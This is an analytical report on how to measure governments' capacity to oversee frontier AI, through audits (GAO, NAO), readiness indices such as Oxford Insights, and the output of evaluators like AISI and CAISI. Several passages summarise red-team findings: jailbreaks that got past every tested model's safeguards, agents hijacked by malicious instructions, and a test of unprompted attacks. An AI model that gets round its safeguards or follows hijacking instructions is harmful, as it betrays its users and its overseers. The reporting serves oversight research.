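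American auditing standards divide a finding into four parts: what should be happening, what is happening, why the two differ, and what harm follows. Suppose a law requires an evaluator to test 12 models before release and it tests seven. The remedy is recruitment if the cause is three vacancies in biology, but recruitment will not help if developers sent five models too late. A headcount does not show which cause applies, but an auditor with access to the files can often find out. The audited agency comments on GAO's draft report, and after publication it has 180 days to tell Congress what it is doing about each recommendation. GAO cannot force the agency to act, but it keeps each recommendation open until satisfied.

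### AI in American finance

GAO's most relevant audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers seven federal financial regulators. Auditors spent 18 months reviewing laws, guidance and training efforts, and interviewed the regulators, banks, technology companies and consumer groups. Their main standard was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of good practices. They compared it with bank supervisors' guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model.

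The guidance from the three banking regulators generally matched the framework. The guidance from the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, was too limited for GAO to compare. It dated from 2016 and covered only models of interest rate risk. The NCUA also has no power to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, although credit unions typically cannot afford to build their own AI. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting that power, but Congress had not acted ten years later.

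The NCUA generally agreed to improve its guidance. Two months later, however, CU Times (2025) reported that the agency had concluded guidance for specific uses of AI would work better. In March 2026, the NCUA told GAO it had launched a web page of AI resources. GAO decided that the page was no substitute for detailed guidance and left the recommendation open. If the NCUA had been assessing itself, it could have counted the page as progress.

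The audit provides less information about the skill of the regulators' staff. GAO listed training courses and working groups but did not test what examiners had learned from them. The examiners' own work is better evidence. In a review of seven large banks, the OCC noticed that some had classified their AI models as low risk, which could mean the models were checked less often. This shows that OCC staff could find a weakness in a bank's own assessment, but not how many weaknesses they missed.

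### Federal AI expertise in 2026

GAO does not appear to have audited CAISI. Its closest recent work concerns the Pentagon, where a small office monitors whether the armed forces use AI safely and lawfully. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each filled post. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 audit behind these figures, recommended that the Pentagon address the office's staffing needs.

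It is hard to say whether ten posts would be enough. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier audit of the Pentagon's workforce, found that the department could not fully identify who worked on AI or which jobs required AI skills. Both audits also concern the military's own use of AI, not the oversight of frontier developers.

Auditors do not always get the access they need. GAO (2026) examined the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the job categories that agencies use to hire AI specialists. The office lost 35% of its staff between December 2024 and March 2026, and 57% of the people who left had at least 11 years of service. The office commented on a draft of the report but refused to meet with GAO, provided none of the requested documents and did not answer written questions. GAO therefore counted the departures from public data but could not establish how they had affected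 the office's work.

### Ofcom before the Online Safety Act

Britain's National Audit Office examined whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the responsible government department had prepared sufficiently for a law that would give Ofcom new powers over online services. Its report, *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), came out before Parliament had passed the law and covered recruitment, costs and the information Ofcom would need to regulate those services.

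Owen (2023), in *New online safety regime will cost £169m, Ofcom says*, reports that Ofcom had recruited 346 people for online safety and needed more than 100 others. Together they would oversee more than 100,000 services, or over 200 per employee. Ofcom expected to spend £169 million by March 2025, including about £56 million by March 2023. That leaves roughly £57 million a year for the last two years, somewhat less than AISI's current budget.

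The NAO concluded that Ofcom had made "a good start" but faced risks that more recruitment would not remove. Many of the services had no presence in Britain. Ofcom also had to set up a fee system and get good data on whether companies were complying and whether its own work was effective.

Parliament passed the law in October 2023. The Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the NAO's work, questioned Ofcom that December and published its report in February 2024. The government replied in May. LBC's *New online safety law may disappoint public without ‘tangible’ change, say MPs* quotes the committee's chair telling Ofcom to speed up its coordination with other regulators.

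Some of the NAO's concerns later proved justified. It had said the whole system could be running in 2025 at the earliest. The main duties on illegal content and child safety did take effect that year, but Ofcom postponed its register of the large services that have extra duties. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to provide information, and 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. More than two years earlier, the NAO had identified the problem of companies with no British presence.

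Governments could audit new AI regulators at the same stage. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, for example, would give GAO time to check the new regulator's recruitment and access to models.

### Whether agencies carried out their AI duties

Researchers can also audit agencies without the right to see their records. Lawrence, Cui and Ho did this in late 2022 for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), which examined whether federal agencies had carried out a law and two executive orders on AI. They divided the three documents into 45 requirements, searched public sources for evidence that each had been met, and scored each as implemented, not implemented or unknown. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

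The study could verify that agencies had implemented 27% of the requirements. Agencies had failed to meet 16% by the deadline, and the status of the other 58% was unknown, so the share implemented could have been between 27% and about 84%. The paper's abstract gives the looser figure of "fewer than 40 percent." The study is strong evidence that agencies were not showing the public what they had done, but weaker evidence that they had failed to implement the requirements.

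One requirement was that agencies with regulatory powers publish a plan listing their legal authority over AI, the information they collected from companies and any rules they were considering. The researchers thought this applied to 41 agencies, of which only five had published a plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, which still counted as published. The health department's plan listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

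Lawrence and her colleagues blamed a lack of expertise, leadership and staff, made worse by vague instructions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later audit of how agencies were implementing AI requirements, supports the point about instructions. It found that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to write a plan. Some of the 36 missing plans may therefore be due to confusion about the law rather than an inability to regulate.

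Later checks found higher compliance, but they covered different duties and agencies. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) looked at the plans that a 2024 White House memorandum required agencies to make for governing their own use of AI.

| Check | What counted as compliance | Agencies | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, 2022 | Published a plan for regulating AI | 41 | 12% |
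| Lawrence and colleagues, 2022 | Published a list of their uses of AI | 78 | 22% |
| Lawrence and colleagues, 2022 | The same, large agencies only | 37 | 43% |
| GAO, 2023 | Met every AI requirement specific to the agency | 23 | 43% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | Published a plan, or a statement that they did not use AI | 35 | 86% |

Part of the rise from 12% to 86% is probably real improvement, because the White House paid more attention to the later requirement. But the 35 agencies in the last row were all large, and restricting the 2022 check of AI uses to large agencies nearly doubled the compliance rate. Neither the 12% nor the 86% figure measures expertise. Stanford HAI also found that 89% of the agencies' chief AI officers held the title on top of another job. Excluding the Pentagon, agencies that requested money for these officers' work asked for an average of $270,000, less than IFP's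 estimate of the cost of one technical employee at CAISI.

GAO made 35 recommendations in its 2023 audit, and agencies had implemented four by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on federal AI requirements. GAO closed one of the four because an executive order by President Biden had met it, but President Trump revoked the order six months later.

### European audits and Article 112

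The European Court of Auditors does not appear to have audited the AI Office, but it has examined how the Commission polices large companies. In a 2020 special report on merger control and antitrust, it found that the Commission used its powers well in the cases it took up, but had limited resources for monitoring markets and finding breaches of competition law itself. It also found that the Commission had not fully dealt with the challenges of digital markets. The AI Office could similarly struggle to find breaches itself if it only has time to read what developers send.

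The Court's 2024 report on the EU's AI ambitions is less useful here because it did not test whether anyone could supervise an AI developer. It assessed the Commission against its own plans for developing the European AI industry, and found weak coordination with national governments and poor tracking of what investments achieved.

Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and competences, and whether it needs stronger enforcement powers and more resources. The Commission must also report by that date on the money, equipment and staff of national authorities. It could use the reports those authorities owe under Article 70. A wider review, due a year later, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act. The 2026 amendments moved other deadlines, so anyone relying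 on these dates should check the current text.

This review will not be an outside audit, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. Article 112 sets no standard for "sufficient", so the Commission must decide what to measure. By August 2028 the Office will have had enforcement powers for two years, so the Commission could report how many models the Office examined, how long each case took and how often its staff found errors that the developer had missed. The Court of Auditors could then check those figures. But the EU's next seven-year budget is due to start in January 2028, so a finding that the Office needs far more money may come after governments have fixed the overall spending limits.

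### Expertise, delay and what auditors test

Auditors may know less about AI than the regulators they audit. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes assessing how well AI regulation works and making it easier to hire AI and data specialists. An audit office without such specialists will tend to check what a generalist can, such as whether a plan exists or a post is vacant.

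Auditing an agency against its workforce plan can reward the wrong thing, because an agency that fills ten vacancies with weak candidates complies while one that hires only six excellent engineers does not. The inspector general's work on Boeing came closer to measuring competence, because it examined what the FAA's own audits were too narrow to find. An auditor could do something similar at AISI or CAISI by choosing ten finished evaluations at random and having outside specialists rerun parts of them. It would be difficult to find specialists who have never worked for the evaluator or for a developer whose model it tested.

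Audits are also slow. The staffing figure for the Pentagon's oversight office was eight months old when GAO published it. An audit of CAISI that began in April 2026 and took as long as the one on financial regulators would end in October 2027. CAISI lost two directors in the first four months of that period. Auditors could publish staffing and access figures every quarter and use slower, full audits to judge quality.

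*Measuring Up*, a May 2026 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, addresses the broader problem of how rarely anyone evaluates AI governance. There is no public audit of CAISI, so researchers cannot check whether its staff numbers or budget agree with an independent judgement of its work.

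## National AI readiness indices

A national AI readiness index scores most of the world's governments at once, whereas an audit examines one agency and can take more than a year. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine AI indices, not all of them about readiness. The readiness indices mostly measure how well a country can adopt AI or cope with its effects. A high score therefore does not show that a government can oversee AI, for example by checking a frontier developer's work.

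### How an index is made

The makers of an index first choose indicators, such as the number of data centres or whether a country has a data protection law. These come in different units, so the makers convert them to a common scale. A common method is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100. If a country's raw value is *x*, its score is

*s* = 100 × (*x* − *x*ₘᵢₙ) / (*x*ₘₐₓ − *x*ₘᵢₙ)

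The makers then give each indicator a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and combine the scores into a weighted mean:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The table scores two invented countries, Arden and Brell, on three indicators.

| Indicator | Lowest and highest country | Arden | Brell | Arden's score | Brell's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre power (megawatts) | 0 and 2,000 | 1,600 | 600 | 80 | 30 |
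| Public services available online | 40% and 90% | 80% | 75% | 80 | 70 |
| Officials who can test a frontier model | 0 and 50 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 70 |

With weights of 50% for data centres, 40% for online services and 10% for testers, Arden scores 73 and Brell scores 50. With weights of 20%, 20% and 60%, Arden scores 38 and Brell scores 62. Both sets of weights are reasonable. An investor deciding where to sell AI products might prefer the first, while someone interested in oversight would prefer the second.

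A weighted mean also lets a country make up for a weakness with an unrelated strength. Arden gets its 73 with only five people who can test a model, and it could raise its total by building more data centres. Scores are also relative to the leading country, so a country with 50 testers scores 100 because no other country has more, even if the job needs 500. If another country built 8,000 megawatts of data centres, Arden's score on that indicator would fall from 80 to 20 even though nothing in Arden had changed. Such an index therefore ranks governments against each other but does not measure the capacity gap.

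### The Oxford Insights index

Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments on technology, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The latest edition, for 2025 (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), scores 195 governments on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Its stated purpose is to assess how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public".

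The main report gives every country's pillar scores but does not list the 69 indicators or their data sources, so the pillar definitions are the best guide to what the pillars cover. None of the six definitions mentions testing a developer's model or inspecting its safeguards. Resilience comes closest because it includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security, but it also covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental effects of AI. Kenya scores higher on resilience than Canada (70.74 versus 67.57), although Canada has had a government AI safety institute since 2024.

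"Policy capacity" here measures whether a government has a clear national vision for AI, assigns resources to it and cooperates internationally, not whether it can oversee AI. The four countries with a perfect score of 100 are Australia, Britain, Egypt and Serbia. The United States scores 92.5 and France 77.5.

The report does not state the weights, but they can be worked out from the published scores. The following weights reproduce the totals of all eight countries checked to within 0.01 points: 25% each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience. Equal weights would move Denmark from 11th place to 5th and China from 8th to 12th, reversing their order as with Arden and Brell.

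With these weights, even if half of the resilience pillar concerned frontier safety, that half would account for 5% of the total score. A country that went from zero to full marks on it would gain five points, the same as it could gain by raising its infrastructure score by 20 points.

The infrastructure pillar and the development and diffusion pillar make up half of the total score. The latter includes how mature a country's AI industry is. This suits an index of who can benefit from AI, but not a measure of the capacity gap, because a larger AI industry raises the score but widens the gap by giving a regulator more to check. Without these two pillars, and with the other weights kept in proportion, the United States falls from first place to fifth, behind Denmark, France, Estonia and the Netherlands.

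Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025, and Spain from 31st to 13th. But according to *Data Critique*, a page from a University of California, Los Angeles, project on AI and development, the 2024 edition measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, using 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. Some of China's rise may therefore come from the new method. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher still, because so little information about its government's projects is public. China scores 49 for public sector adoption, well below Uganda's 71.

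The first version of the 2025 edition also contained errors. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports the original December ranks, which put the Philippines 49th, China 6th and South Korea 8th. The corrected version, published a month later, puts them 43rd, 8th and 5th. A difference of two or three places between countries is therefore weak evidence that one is better prepared for AI.

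### The IMF and UNESCO instruments

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, scores 174 countries on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It was designed to help economists judge which countries could gain from AI and absorb the disruption to jobs. Only the regulation component comes close to measuring oversight, and it uses general measures of government effectiveness and of how well a country's laws adapt to digital business. A country with good courts and a competent civil service can score highly without employing anyone who has tested an AI model.

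*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the IMF index and an earlier edition of Oxford's. Both indices probably reflect the general quality of a country's government and digital services, which would make their scores correlate even if neither captured oversight. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of construct validity than such agreement usually is.

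National AI readiness indices agree only weakly with one another. The average correlation between five leading indices was 0.47, and it fell to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati added two that focus on AI governance and responsible AI. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, compared with four for the United States. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in timing and coverage (one index has only 36 countries). But even the innovation and research measures in six of the indices, which were supposed to capture similar things, had an average correlation of only 0.58.

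UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, designed its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help countries follow its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A national team works with UNESCO to complete a questionnaire about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. The result is a country report with recommendations rather than a ranking. This format can explain why a government lacks staff, which a score cannot, but it makes countries hard to compare. The questions cover topics such as data protection, public procurement and internet access, and are of little use for judging whether officials could examine a frontier model.

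### The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries

One recent assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, examines how prepared 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included staff of Chinese developers such as Alibaba and MiniMax.

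The researchers answered up to 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has a national AI safety institute. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, on each of 22 indicators in six dimensions. Each tier has its own conditions, and the researchers gave the country the highest tier whose conditions it met, without counting or weighting the answers. The report describes countries in the top two tiers, S and A, as having "relatively stable arrangements".

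| Indicator | Dimension | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | Institutions and organisation | About two thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | Monitoring and response | About two thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | Institutions and organisation | More than half |
| Safety research | Technical safety and evaluation | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | Verification and compliance | More than 40% |
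| Red teaming and system tests | Technical safety and evaluation | Under 40% |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Verification and compliance | About a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | Technical safety and evaluation | About a fifth |

Institutions were the most developed dimension, while technical evaluation, verification and accountability were weaker. This fits the staffing evidence, since a government can write a standard sooner than it can assemble a team of testers. The researchers also note that red teaming and safety research depend more directly on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment.

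The size of the difference is less reliable because the tiers are harder to reach on some indicators than on others. For standards, a country can reach tier A by adopting an international AI standard word for word, taking part in the committee that writes such standards, and publishing a plan. For deployment controls, tier A requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with a capable regulator would miss tier A if companies gave it no reason to act.

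The assessment has no question about the number of technical staff. One question is whether a country has a dedicated public budget for AI governance. CAISI's budget would earn the same "yes" as AISI's much larger one. The assessment also covers companies and universities. A country can reach tier A for red teaming if its domestic institutions have published adversarial tests and system-level evaluations, and the listed sources include developers' own safety reports. The United States could therefore qualify based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models, even if CAISI published nothing. France, Germany and Italy also get credit for EU rules that the AI Office enforces.

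The researchers relied on public documents, mainly laws, official announcements and membership lists, and used news coverage only for leads. A "no" means they found no evidence in the sources they searched, and they warn that the arrangement might still exist. Governments that publish little, or that test partly in secret as the United States does, will look less prepared than they are.

For these reasons the researchers give no country totals and write that the sample "should not be interpreted as a judgment or ranking" of any country's governance capacity. They chose the 24 countries partly because information about them was available, so the shares in the table do not describe the world as a whole. Ranking countries by their number of top tiers would give public consultation the same weight as red teaming.

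### Scoring the text of policies

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) scores the written AI policies of China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. For each, the researchers collect a "portfolio" of laws, strategies, funding programmes and guidance, because a single famous law can mislead. They score the portfolio on criteria that include whether the responsible institutions can carry out its commitments. Each score corresponds to a written description of that level, and the researchers record the provision that justifies it.

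This has two advantages over the Oxford index. Anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the provision behind it. Prabhakar and colleagues also keep computing power, economic size and the AI workforce out of the policy score, so a country doesn't score higher just for having a large AI industry.

A policy text can only show that a government has promised resources. Suppose a staffing scale runs from 0, for no mention of staff, to 3, for a named body with a stated number of posts. The AI Office would have scored 3 as soon as the Commission announced its planned staff, although the office took about two years to reach that number. To turn a promise into capacity, a legislature has to provide the money, the agency has to fill the posts, and the people it hires need access to models. Any of these steps can fail without changing the text. For example, Article 70 of the AI Act provides for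 adequate staff at national authorities, but many member states were late in choosing those authorities.

Scores based on policy texts can also be too low. AISI has no statutory basis, so a study that gives credit for statutory duties could underrate one of the best-staffed evaluators in the world. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers policy "on paper" and does not estimate how well anyone enforces it.

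### High scores beside weak oversight

The table sets the corrected Oxford ranks beside what is known about each country's oversight of frontier developers.

| Country | Overall rank | Resilience score | Oversight of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 78.3 | CAISI has a $10 million appropriation, no compulsory powers and no permanent head |
| France | 2 | 88.6 | The AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for general-purpose models |
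| Britain | 3 | 83.3 | AISI has over 100 technical staff but no legal right to examine a model |
| China | 8 | 77.3 | Developers must file most public chatbots with a regulator after a security assessment |
| Canada | 12 | 67.6 | It has a safety institute, but its main AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |

The United States is the clearest case of a country that ranks high on readiness but has little capacity to oversee developers. It ranks first overall and ninth for resilience, but CAISI, the centre that tests its companies' models, has less money than IFP estimates even a limited version of the centre would need. Britain has far more testers than the United States, yet it ranks two places lower. China can require companies to act before they release a chatbot, a power that neither CAISI nor Britain's AISI has, though this does not show that Chinese officials test the models well.

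The index also has no score for the EU AI Office, because it scores only countries. The office is reflected only indirectly, in the scores of the 27 member states, which its staffing barely affects. Yet one new hire at the office would matter more for the oversight of OpenAI in France than most of what the French score measures.

### In defence of the indices

Most of these comparisons use the indices for a purpose their makers did not intend. Oxford Insights set out to measure whether governments can use AI for public benefit, and the IMF wanted to know how economies would cope with it. Most countries have no frontier developer, so it matters more whether their officials can buy AI sensibly and protect people from its misuse than whether they can red-team an unreleased model. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* describes a narrower measure of how prepared central governments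 are to use AI themselves. It has no 2025 figures for the United States or Germany because they did not take part. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of frontier oversight, but it matters less for a measure of governments' own use of AI.

*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) similarly defends a cybersecurity model that assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. The model rates national institutions, not what happens inside people's homes, which the paper considers a limit of scope rather than a fault. A country can earn a good rating for public awareness by running a campaign, even if few people see it. The paper objects to funders and governments treating the rating as proof that people are protected, since such scores influence hundreds of millions of dollars in aid.

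Index makers are still partly responsible for how others use their work. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index", such as by publishing glossy strategies or setting up showcase institutions. Under the apparent Oxford weights, a strategy that raised a country's policy capacity score from 50 to 100 would add five points to its total, while hiring 20 people to test frontier models might add nothing. An index could reduce this temptation by reporting facts about oversight separately from the total: how many technical staff the responsible body employs, whether it can legally demand access to a model, and how many models it examined in the past year.

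## Measuring what government evaluators produce

The number of models a body examined in the past year is one measure of its output. An evaluator that keeps finding real flaws must have some capacity, whatever its headcount. A body that publishes little may lack capacity, but it may also be keeping its findings secret or be unable to get access to the models.

### Six indicators

| Indicator | How to compute it |
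|---|---|
| Share of major releases tested | Models tested, divided by all models that meet a rule set in advance |
| Time to result | Median days from first access to the first finding sent to the developer or government |
| Risk areas covered | Filled cells in a grid of models and risk areas, divided by all cells |
| New flaws confirmed | Flaws the developer had missed and later accepted as real, sorted by severity |
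| Agreement with later results | Findings that an independent team reproduced, divided by findings that one tried to reproduce |
| Tools adopted | Outside organisations that have published results made with the tool |

The first indicator, the share of major releases tested, depends on what counts as a major release. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. That rule is sensible, but an agency that applies it after the fact can leave out models it failed to test. An agency can also test a high share of models while testing each in only a few risk areas. For example, 12 major models and four risk areas make 48 pairings. An agency that tests nine of the models but only 18 of the pairings has covered 75% of releases and 38% of the pairings.

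The second indicator should measure time from the date the evaluator gets access, so that a developer's delay in granting access doesn't make the evaluator look slow. Access dates are rarely public, so outsiders usually have to count from the announcement or release. New flaws are even harder for outsiders to count, because only the developer knows which ones it had already found. An evaluator can also inflate its total by splitting one flaw across several reports.

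### AISI's record

AISI's best-known result comes from its April 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found continued improvement on short hacking challenges and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. One simulation, an attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The New York Times. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, but AISI may have had access before the announcement, so the evaluation may have taken longer than six days.

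Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, so AISI's tests independently confirmed a known danger. AISI also ran similar tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish. Neither company could easily have compared the two models before release.

AISI publishes on a narrower range of risks than it tests, so a count based on its website would miss some of its work. Five of its 2026 posts name the models it set out to test in the title or summary. Four are about cyberattacks, and the fifth is about whether GPT-6 Astra carries out attacks in simulations without being told to. None covers biological weapons, and none is devoted to a Gemini model. But The New York Times watched AISI staff break a chatbot's safeguards against helping with a biological weapon, and reported that AISI had found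 major gaps in every leading model it tested, including Gemini.

The number of confirmed flaws is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" in models before release, but that count may include flaws the developers already knew about. OpenAI gave a more useful account in September 2025, reporting that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards and that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

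If AISI can always break a model's safeguards, the effort each attack takes is a better measure than the number of successful attacks. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, pooled two years of tests on more than 30 models. Testers got around the safeguards of every system they attacked, but the time this took rose about 40-fold, from minutes to hours, between two models released six months apart. Only an evaluator that has run comparable tests for several years can produce a trend like this.

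AISI does best on the last indicator. CAISI used an agent built into AISI's Inspect software to test a Chinese model in April 2026, which is stronger evidence of adoption than a download count. In June AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which describes the rest of its testing system in enough detail for other organisations to build their own. However, two evaluators who use the same software can be affected by the same bug, so agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence.

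Guidance is harder to score. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need, including for risks that arise while a model is still in development. AISI isn't trying to make them compulsory, though they could later feed into formal standards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced a similar document in July from a network with ten members, including the EU and the United States. Each document counts as one output once published, but a better measure is how many developers change their practices in response, and it is too early to know that.

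### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese and American models

CAISI's full public evaluations since 2025 appear to be of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

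These results probably gave users information that DeepSeek had not, since a developer has little reason to advertise such weaknesses. But the announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", so a reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI had picked tests that favoured American companies.

The next DeepSeek evaluation dealt with part of that worry. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, and committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. To combine the scores it used a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

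*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the scores, then put ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI rated V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had implied that V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which was two months old.

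The disagreement seems to come from which tests each side chose, not how they ran them, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 got 90% and Opus 4.6 got 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 got 44% and Opus got 60%. Of all the evaluations here, CAISI's most clearly added to the developer's report. CAISI also found V4 cheaper to use than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that an agency intent on promoting American AI might have left out.

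CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models. NIST (2026) published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release. The full CAISI report used its own tests and Z.ai's reported results. It found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, although anyone who runs such a model can get around its safeguards. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In CAISI's test on ExploitBench, which tracks progress towards turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. The joint evaluation found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading closed American models.

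The two institutes' separate findings are hard to compare. In July AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, while CAISI had put V4 eight months behind overall. These figures are close, but they measure different things, so they can't be used to check each other. Even on the same benchmark, careful teams can get different scores. CAISI notes that its results on a popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing limits.

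Far fewer evaluations of American models are public. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published both evaluations. NIST's list of CAISI publications has no evaluation of an American model since June 2026. CAISI's public reports therefore cover China's leading releases well and American ones hardly at all, although its agreements are with American developers.

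### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office has produced requests and questions but, as far as the public record shows, no model evaluation. Its first formal requests for information, in August, concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 providers in two tracks, one on the risks of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the Office or published summaries of their training data.

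By November the Commission had followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many safety incidents the companies had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a model off the market.

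The six indicators suit a regulator poorly at this stage. A few lawyers with a template could produce thirty letters, but judging the replies takes skill. Better measures would be the share of replies in which the Office found an error, and how often it tested a claim itself. The signatories of an open letter summarised by Uuk, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, similarly want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about their computing use and evaluation results. Three months of silence on testing is only weak evidence that the Office can't do it, since even the FDA, with far more experience, takes longer than that to review a novel drug.

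### When results are secret

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026).

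NIST's list shows that the halt was narrower than ABC News suggested in November. After June, CAISI published work on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. It also issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. The guidance recommends ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The Trump administration told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models, which may be why those continued. CAISI published at least three evaluations in the nine months before the reported order and three in the six months after it, so an outsider who only counted evaluations would conclude that nothing had changed.

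Other American testing is even less visible. The director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see results from the classified cyber tests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration withheld key documents from a nonprofit, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

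Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to break a safeguard helps attackers. Governments could still publish the number of models tested, the median time to a result, and how many flaws developers confirmed and fixed. An auditor with security clearance could check those figures against the underlying files.

### What a count of tests rewards

An agency judged by its number of reports will tend to choose easy tests. Models with public weights, such as GLM-5.2, are the easiest to get, while developers control access to closed models. AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times, so they can't answer some questions however skilled they are.

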